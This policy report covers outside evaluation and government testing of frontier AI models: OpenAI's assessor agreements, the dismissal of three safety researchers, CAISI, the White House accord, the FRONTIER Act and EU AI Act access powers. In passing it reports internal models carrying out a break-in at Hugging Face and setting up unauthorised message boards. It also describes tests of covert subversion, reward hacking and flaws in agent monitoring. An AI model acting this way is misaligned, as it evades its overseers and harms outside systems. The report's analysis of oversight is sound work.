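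All of this depended on OpenAI being willing to disclose the incident and invite outside assessors in. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, said he believed the attack was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily.

### The three-week monitoring review

A second outside team was on site at the same time. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI issued them never left the premises.

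The assessors found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Their findings apply to the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the review ended. Under another of the terms, OpenAI could redact sensitive information and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The need to keep security flaws private doesn't justify that term. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had been able to tell readers about important redactions, so OpenAI applied different standards of openness to two reviews that overlapped by several days. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

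Neither review gave the outside researchers a way to confirm that OpenAI had acted on their findings. An agreement could let the same researchers return a month later to repeat their tests. This would take little extra work because they would already know the system, and it would give the company independent evidence of whether its repairs worked.

### The agreements of 16 November

On 12 September, Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in opening itself to outside evaluators, and promised them "employee-like access". On 16 November, in a post called *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It said assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and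 checkpoints (versions of models saved partway through training). Each organisation's access depends on its task.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, some staff | Agreed claims, models and periods |
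| Goodfire | Study the inside of models to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, test monitoring again | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One training run |
| Transluce | Find gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI applies after a model's initial training | Models, safety documents, researchers | OpenAI approves each in advance |

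Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. These precise claims are easier to check than a general statement that a model is safe. Apollo has also promised to list the questions it could not assess. But if its researchers find a serious problem unrelated to the four claims, they have no clear right to pursue it.

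OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo will write two public reports. OpenAI can request the redaction of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not because it dislikes the finding. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are a clear improvement on the summer's monitoring review, although Apollo could still publish a conclusion without the evidence that would persuade a sceptic.

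METR's task is broader in that it will set its own priorities and decide which experiments to try next within the training run that OpenAI selected. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work, is a sensible place to look for misbehaviour because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If a similar model came out of a smaller training run, METR's first assessment would not cover it.

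Goodfire has a different role from the other three. Its researchers study the internal workings of models, and they will mostly report to OpenAI's staff, who will use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns as the work goes on. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may do more than the others to make OpenAI's models safer, but because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, it is closer to a specialist supplier than to an external evaluator.

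### Whether this is employee-like access

Critics said almost immediately that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access. She said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of an assessor's team.

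OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A spokesperson added that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI for statements about things they learn informally.

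Ahmad has a point. An assessor who wants to know whether training rewarded deception will learn more from checkpoints and reward data than from Slack. Many employees never see checkpoints or reward data, and METR may see more of OpenAI's largest training run than most of the company's staff do.

But Altman promised access like an employee's, which is valuable largely because employees are free to follow a lead. During the Hugging Face investigation, several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, outside the dates under investigation. An assessor with only the data for an agreed period might never have learned this.

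They could also publish what the researchers told them. Under Apollo's terms, Apollo can publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule has a legitimate purpose, since an engineer may misremember, and publishing the error would be unfair to the company. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but the company under assessment still decides whether to confirm its own employee's account.

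OpenAI's own wording fairly clearly describes something less than employee-like access, since it offers only "some of the same" resources, for tasks defined in advance. Mowshowitz agrees, though he also thinks people should be glad that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily and with credible partners. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord on superintelligence and did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI calls the programme a first phase, so it could still keep the pledge later. A second round of agreements that let assessors choose whom to speak to would be one sign that it is doing so.

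### The dismissed researchers

Around the start of October, between Altman's pledge and the agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The researchers called this a pretext, and two of the three believe they were fired for their contact with outside evaluators.

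Balesni gave the most specific account, writing that OpenAI told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He invited OpenAI to send the three any specific concerns in writing.

OpenAI disputes this version. It told the Wall Street Journal that an investigation had confirmed the mishandling of information outside established procedures. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. Korbak had earlier written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does, and very happy to be allowed to say so. This supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerates criticism somewhat,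 but isn't evidence of how it treats private conversations with evaluators.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged breach, and the researchers can't prove that they never shared anything they shouldn't have. Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. The relationship continued, and METR was one of the four organisations in November.

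In an open letter, the three warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking, and asked OpenAI to support open dialogue between its own safety researchers and outside ones. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. But regardless of who is right, an employee who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs and doesn't know exactly what they did wrong has good reason to say as little as possible to an evaluator.

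Staff at OpenAI chose the first 285 transcripts they gave the Hugging Face investigators by searching for signs of a break-in. The investigators needed to know this to interpret their data. If an engineer had mentioned it over lunch before anyone asked, the engineer would have been sharing non-public information about OpenAI's internal work outside any formal procedure. An employee in that position should be able to look up whether the conversation is allowed.

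Under Apollo's agreement, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. The rule gives Apollo a procedure to follow and reduces the risk of accidental leaks, but it doesn't protect the employee and makes a confidential warning almost impossible. If an employee wanted to report that a manager was hiding test results, OpenAI would probably learn of the contact before Apollo heard the allegation.

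A better rule would name the evaluators staff may speak to, list the few kinds of information they must not share, and permit everything else. Anthropic's terms for METR, which restrict three subjects, come close to this. If the company thought an employee had broken the rule, it would have to tell them which restriction they had breached, and show the evidence to someone independent of the managers involved before dismissing them. Evaluators already owe a duty of confidentiality, so this reviewer could treat a remark to METR as less serious than the same remark to a competitor.

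Such a rule would need to be in both the company's employment terms and its contract with the evaluator, because an employee usually can't enforce an agreement between two other parties. In the October dispute, it would have required OpenAI to show an independent reviewer what the three had disclosed and to whom. If their misconduct did go beyond talking to evaluators, OpenAI could have proved it without publishing the confidential details.

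## Government testing by agreement in the United States and the United Kingdom

METR, Apollo and the other external assessors working with OpenAI and Anthropic are private organisations, so they have only the powers that a company agrees to give them. A legislature could give a government evaluator a right to test, but neither Congress nor the UK Parliament has done so yet. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) therefore both obtain unreleased models by agreement with the companies, though they can draw on government expertise and secrets that private evaluators lack.

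### How CAISI obtains models

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The Trump administration later renamed it and shifted its focus from safety research towards standards and national security, according to The Next Web. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities.

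On 5 May 2026, CAISI extended its testing agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and carry out related research. The Next Web attributes the expansion to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model announced in April that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Google, Microsoft or xAI could have built a similar model, and the government had no arrangement for testing it before public release.

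By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which is probably CAISI's biggest advantage over a private evaluator. An evaluator needs to know the correct answer to judge a model's advice about a weapon, and for some weapons that answer is classified. Specialists from other agencies can join the evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.

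CAISI's name changed again after President Trump ordered agencies in September to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses the new name and still describes the center's agreements with developers as voluntary. The center is to lead unclassified evaluations and focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, so the classified work presumably depends on other agencies.

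CAISI must also guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. It can still test those companies' models honestly, but this duty might make it reluctant to publish findings that a foreign regulator could use against them. It has less reason to withhold findings about foreign models. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, without needing anyone's agreement, because anyone can download the model's weights.

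### What happens if a developer declines

NIST's announcement of the agreements mentions no duty to submit a particular model, no minimum period of access and no penalty for declining, and it describes product improvements that follow from testing as voluntary. The Next Web reports that the agreements are not contracts and that companies can withdraw at any time. CAISI can't subpoena documents or delay a release. A company that discovered a dangerous capability in its new model could legally withhold the model from CAISI and release it anyway.

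A draft executive order, which Politico published on 22 May, proposed giving government testers 90 days of access before release. Trump postponed signing it after industry figures, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, objected (PPC Land, 2026). In the order he signed on 2 June, he asked for about a month (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). That is close to the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice, so it should be enough for one careful evaluation, but not for much retesting after the developer makes changes.

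Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step. They risked little by praising it, because it relies on what Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls "voluntary preclearance". A company that found a month too long could give less time.

The government can still press developers informally. Companies that cooperate with CAISI hope to avoid stricter legislation, and many of them want to sell to federal agencies. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. That dispute was not about testing, but a company would probably consider it before refusing to let CAISI test its models.

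Pressure of this kind is a poor substitute for a legal right, because officials can use it for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. The evaluator can come under this pressure too. The White House chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI and then pushed him out after four days, reportedly because of his connection to Anthropic, which it was fighting. CAISI doesn't depend on Anthropic for funding, as a hired evaluator might, but it does depend on an administration that has its own quarrels with the companies CAISI tests.

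UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is in a similar legal position. It isn't a regulator, and it can't require a developer to hand over a model or wait for its results. For example, it had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no legal power to demand more time or delay the launch.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. The company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they don't hack into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent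 auditor or evaluator from outside the company will check this too. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The board committee is a useful addition, because a route to the board is the main thing missing from the terms Anthropic has announced for METR. However, the outside auditor has to assess only whether the controls "are operating as intended", so a company whose controls are meant to do very little could pass. For example, if a company's policy is to review one in every thousand alerts about its agents, and staff do so, the control operates as intended.

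The accord is unenforceable because it is a statement of intent, with no legal force and no penalty for a company that breaks its promise. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and that the companies will develop the standards at their own regular meetings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A signatory could hire an undemanding consultant, keep the report private and leave the problems unfixed without breaking any law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it might pursue one that falsely claimed to have an external auditor, but it would be much harder to prove that an auditor was too friendly.

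Still, the promise has probably had some effect, since OpenAI linked its November agreements with outside assessors to the accord. The signatories also accept that lawmakers might one day make the four layers compulsory, according to wording quoted by The Western Journal. A White House group called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days to recommend a federal response, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*. Its recommendations should therefore arrive in early 2027, unless the White House extends the deadline.

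### The bills in Congress

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Title I covers CAISI, transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. It would apply to frontier developers with revenues above $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. These developers would have to publish a safety framework, issue a safety report before deploying each new frontier model and report accidents to CAISI. The draft would also give CAISI a statutory basis and have it license "independent verification organizations" to audit developers.

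The sponsors split up the draft because, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The rules for the most powerful models became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July. The Act has three tiers of duties, and a developer in a higher tier must also meet the requirements of the lower tiers. The table is based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

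| Tier | Who belongs to it | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside audit every year; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
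| Very large frontier developer | Has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Retain a licensed verifier for ongoing assessment |

The annual auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework. The verifier, who assesses the company on an ongoing basis and can see unredacted records at any time, judges whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are good enough. "Good enough" means that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a strange standard for a verifier to apply, because an expert on biological weapons may be able to estimate how much a model would help an attacker but has no particular skill in estimating the value of faster drug discovery or cheaper software. A large enough estimate of the benefits could also justify a very dangerous model.

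The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a developer choose its own verifier, but only from those licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Applicants for a license would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, disclose their funding and submit a plan for assessing companies. The developer could pay the auditor for its annual audit, but neither could have a financial interest in the other.

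The rules on losing a licence are the cleverest part of the bill. If a model turns out to lack adequate safeguards, the Under Secretary must revoke the licence of the verifier that approved it, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing, even when they hope to keep the client. But it also gives them a reason to list every weakness they can think of, in case one later matters, and developers may then overlook the serious ones.

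### Who could stop a release

A verifier under the FRONTIER Act can't block a model, but if it concludes that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. The Secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for breaking the bill's rules on transparency, audits and verification.

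How often the Secretary could use these powers would depend largely on how courts interpret "imminent". The sponsors present them as emergency powers, but the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through a single incident of certain kinds. Under a literal reading, a model stored on a server could present such a risk today even if nobody plans to misuse it. A judge might accept that reading, which would let the Secretary act before most releases, or require something closer to an emergency, which would almost never let the Secretary act.

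Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the independent verification model, supports the bill but would like the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early. For example, a verifier might find that a moderately skilled attacker could get past a model's biology safeguards, and the company might prefer to fix the weaknesses after launch. If the courts read "imminent" narrowly, the Secretary could do nothing about the launch. A power to set a deadline for repairs would suit this case better than a power to shut the model down.

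The bill would stop states from setting their own rules for AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It targets laws including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and enforce most of the federal duties. The sponsors want to avoid rules that differ from state to state, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026). The original draft went further, with a three-year ban on state laws governing how companies build AI models.

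The new federal rules could also weaken over time. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, some of those models could fall outside the rules, and only Congress could change the rules to cover them.

None of this is close to becoming law. The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and in part to the Science Committee, on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September. On 17 September Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and said he hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote on a combined package in December.

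*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it. The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party, which should help, but some of the incoming committee chairs are already lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

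### A test that expires

OpenAI proposed a different system in a blueprint published on 2 June. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, so companies could no longer decline a test. But CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would still decide whether to deploy the model, but would have to publish the findings and its response. If a lack of staff or computers, or anything else, kept CAISI from finishing in time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

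In an Institute for Security and Technology analysis of the blueprint, Khan argues that such a test binds a developer only as far as CAISI can carry it out. A company has to wait for the findings and explain publicly why it disagrees with them if CAISI has plenty of staff, but only has to wait for the deadline if CAISI is overloaded.

If CAISI had 30 days for each evaluation and enough specialists to run three at once, and five companies submitted models in the same month, two of them could release without a completed test. Submissions could easily cluster like this because AI companies often respond to a rival's launch with one of their own. A company with something to hide could also choose to submit in a busy month. A president or Congress that wanted weaker oversight could cut CAISI's budget instead of repealing the law, with much the same effect.

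CAISI has fewer than 200 staff, according to The Next Web. Khan reads the draft Great American AI Act as implying about $100 million a year in funding for CAISI. She thinks computing power for tests would be relatively cheap, and that the harder costs would be classified facilities and staff who could earn far more at AI companies. Special hiring rules might let CAISI recruit faster but wouldn't close the pay gap.

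The obvious remedy, forbidding release until CAISI has finished, would let a slow agency hold up a harmless model indefinitely, and a hostile administration could be slow on purpose. The government's recent treatment of Anthropic makes that fear fairly realistic. As a compromise, Khan suggests that a missed deadline lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission. US environmental law offers a precedent. A court can set a new deadline for a lead agency that is late, but the project's sponsor does not get its permit automatically.

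An extension would still only give CAISI time to report. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published a proposal under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. That power would address Khan's other objection, that publishing a warning doesn't prevent the release. Holding a company liable after a release may deter some carelessness, but it can't reverse harm such as a pandemic.

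The FRONTIER Act avoids the deadline problem because its verifiers work continuously and no permission expires. But the Commerce Department would need enough experts to judge a verifier's urgent referral within days, and the country would need enough verifiers to meet demand. Training people to assess a frontier model takes much longer than writing the licensing rules, for which the Under Secretary has 180 days.

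Khan questions whether private verifiers are the right choice. The federal government uses accredited private assessors to check cloud services because there are too many services for officials to check. There are only about five frontier developers, so officials could assess them directly, and the developers wouldn't be paying their own assessors. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act value the flexibility of the private model. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, and Fathom expects competing verifiers to keep improving their methods. They may well do so, but companies may also prefer the most lenient verifier, so the government would have to be willing to revoke licences.

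Khan also warns about the timing of federal pre-emption. Congress can override state law with a single sentence in a statute, but agreeing on test methods and finding enough qualified assessors may take years. If pre-emption comes first, developers could spend those years free of state rules such as SB 53, which is already in force, and under federal duties that nobody can yet carry out properly. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until the federal system is working.

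### The case for keeping it voluntary

CAISI completed its 40 evaluations under voluntary agreements, without any new statute, while Congress has mostly produced draft legislation. CAISI wrote the agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with changes in AI. If a 2024 law had prescribed particular tests, officials might now have to run tests that every model passes.

Developers may also be more open with an evaluator who can't punish them. They have given CAISI unreleased models and versions with no safeguards, though sharing these carries some legal and commercial risk. If CAISI could use what it found to block a release, company lawyers would probably advise engineers to hand over only what the law required and to answer questions in writing, so CAISI might learn less even with a stronger right to information.

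Security is another reason for caution, because a government evaluation can produce detailed instructions for attacking a computer network or making a pathogen. Such material is probably easier to protect within a small group of people who trust one another than in a formal process with hearings, appeals and several agencies.

Some of these arguments apply more to badly designed laws than to mandatory testing. Congress could create a right of access and leave the choice of tests to specialists, which would preserve most of the flexibility. It could also keep the results confidential, as US law generally does with bank examiners' reports. The FRONTIER Act calls for secure methods of submitting sensitive reports and protecting trade secrets.

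The argument that voluntary testing encourages openness is harder to answer, because people do speak more freely to someone who has no power over them. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which have worked with CAISI longest, both proposed compulsory testing in June, so they evidently don't think it would ruin the relationship. They may have mixed motives, since Khan notes that the cost of audits and evaluations could also deter smaller competitors.

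A voluntary agreement works best when a company expects a good result or doesn't much mind a bad one. It is least reliable when a company is about to release an important product, has reason to expect bad results, and is a few weeks ahead of a competitor. A legal duty to submit the model for testing would matter most in that situation, even if companies kept cooperating informally at other times.

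## External evaluators and Commission powers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a company's model and fine the company if it refuses, which neither CAISI nor UK AISI can do. The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026. The Act doesn't require developers to bring in external evaluators, but they can commit to doing so by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which can help them show that they comply with the Act. The Code allows exceptions to this commitment, and the developer initially decides whether one applies.

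The relevant rules cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter wrote in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises these companies.

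### What the Code promises an evaluator

Appendix 3.5 of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' (2025) chapter in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commits a developer to having independent external evaluators test its model, in addition to its own tests. This commitment applies to each systemic risk separately. Every signatory must consider at least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation.

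The developer chooses the evaluator, which must have expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. The evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and the developer must not control its conclusions. The Code doesn't forbid payment or specify how much would create dependence. An evaluator that earned half its income from one developer would presumably be too dependent, but one that earned a tenth might not be.

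Evaluators should get adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and relevant information about its training and earlier test results. They should also get enough computing power to repeat failed runs. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for an evaluation, so a developer could try to justify a shorter one. Developers can't store or analyse the evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission, because they could use the questions to train a model that would do well on the next test without being any safer.

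The developer must explain to the AI Office, in a document called a Model Report, whether and how the evaluator's input affected its decision to release the model. It doesn't have to reply to the evaluator, and it could still ignore a warning, but it would have to tell the AI Office that it had done so. It must also justify its choice of evaluator and include any available report from them.

The rules on publication are clearest for evaluators who test a model after release. The developer must give an adequate number of them free access, including to the chain of thought and to a version with minimal safeguards. It can't retaliate against them for publishing if they follow rules such as not deliberately disrupting the service. It normally can't delay publication more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, but it can take longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication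 would materially increase the risk.

Evaluators who test before release have less protection. The developer must include their reports in the Model Report in a way that lets them keep control over publication, but that also respects existing confidentiality agreements. A developer could argue that a contract letting it veto publication is one of those agreements. The evaluator could reasonably reply that a company that can suppress a conclusion has considerable influence over it, but the Code is less clear on this than it is for testing after release.

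### When a developer can do without an evaluator

A developer can skip external evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment and had a Model Report sent to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

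The new model must then meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. The model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. And the developer must not know of any other difference, such as in the model's design or behaviour, that could be expected to make it materially more dangerous.

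A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might easily qualify. If it were worse than the original at biology but better at finding software flaws, the developer could skip the external biology tests but would still need an external evaluator for cyberattacks. This seems a sensible use of scarce experts, who would learn more from testing a new flagship model.

The other exception applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. It must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It can then proceed without one, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't say how much caution this requires.

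### What counts as appropriate access

The Code often uses the term "appropriate", which it defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative approaches. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels that they believe correspond to these standards. The levels combine access to the model with information about it, because an evaluator who can examine a model's internals but doesn't know how it was trained may misread the results.

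| Level | What the evaluator gets | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | Best practice | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | State of the art | A release with a significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | More innovative methods | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

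Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. At AL1, they can question the model and try to get past its refusals. At AL2, they can also see the probabilities behind its answers, which makes measurements less noisy. At AL3, they can train the model further or examine its internal activations, which may reveal abilities that no prompt brought out. More access makes evaluators less likely to miss a danger. It can also prevent false alarms by giving them the context to recognise a faulty test.

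A malicious evaluator could misuse the same access, for instance by using a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage such risks but concede that some of the tools aren't ready. For example, secure enclaves, which let people run computations on data they can't see, still require all parties to be online at once. Companies must also find staff to run the safeguards, often just before a launch, when those staff are busiest.

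The levels would make negotiations clearer, because an evaluator could ask for AL2 and both sides would know roughly what that meant. But they don't determine which level a developer owes. The Code defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as best, so if every company gave evaluators black-box access, that might count as best practice. Under a more demanding recital, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a developer can conclusively rule out the risk by simpler means. On Charnock and colleagues' scale, this suggests AL2 as the usual minimum for a risky model. The Code also lists activations and gradients, which belong to AL3, among the kinds of access that may be appropriate.

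### From a claimed exception to a fine

The Act lets the Commission examine a model itself when it doubts the developer's account. Suppose a company with €20 billion in annual revenue has signed the Code and releases a model without external evaluation, claiming that the model is similarly safe to its predecessor for every systemic risk.

The company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to make this claim, but it must justify the claim in its Model Report. The AI Office should receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later. It must send an interim report without delay, but that report doesn't have to justify the exception. The AI Office might therefore not learn the company's reasons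 until three weeks after customers start using the model.

A wrong claim doesn't automatically lead to a fine, because the Code is voluntary. But Article 55 of the Act requires developers to evaluate these models and reduce their systemic risks, and a company that skipped necessary tests may have broken that requirement. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company, the maximum is €600 million.

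Suppose members of the Act's scientific panel of independent experts find that the public version gives worryingly good advice about pathogens. Article 90 lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model may pose a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from the company on its behalf. The company doesn't have to answer the panel directly, and it can't be penalised because of the alert alone. The AI Office doesn't have to act on an alert, and it can investigate without one.

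The AI Office might start by requesting information under Article 91, such as the benchmark scores behind the exception. The company must reply, and the Commission can fine it for not replying or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do this to check compliance only after finding the information from Article 91 insufficient. To investigate a systemic risk, as it would after this alert, it can evaluate the model without requesting information first.

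The Commission then adopts a decision requesting access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) requires the decision to state the legal basis, reasons, deadline, possible fines and technical means of access. As in the draft version, the Commission can request all the access that the company's employees have. It can also make the company turn off logging that would reveal which tests the officials ran. Anthropic gives METR employee-like access voluntarily, but under the regulation a company is legally required to provide such access if the evaluation needs it.

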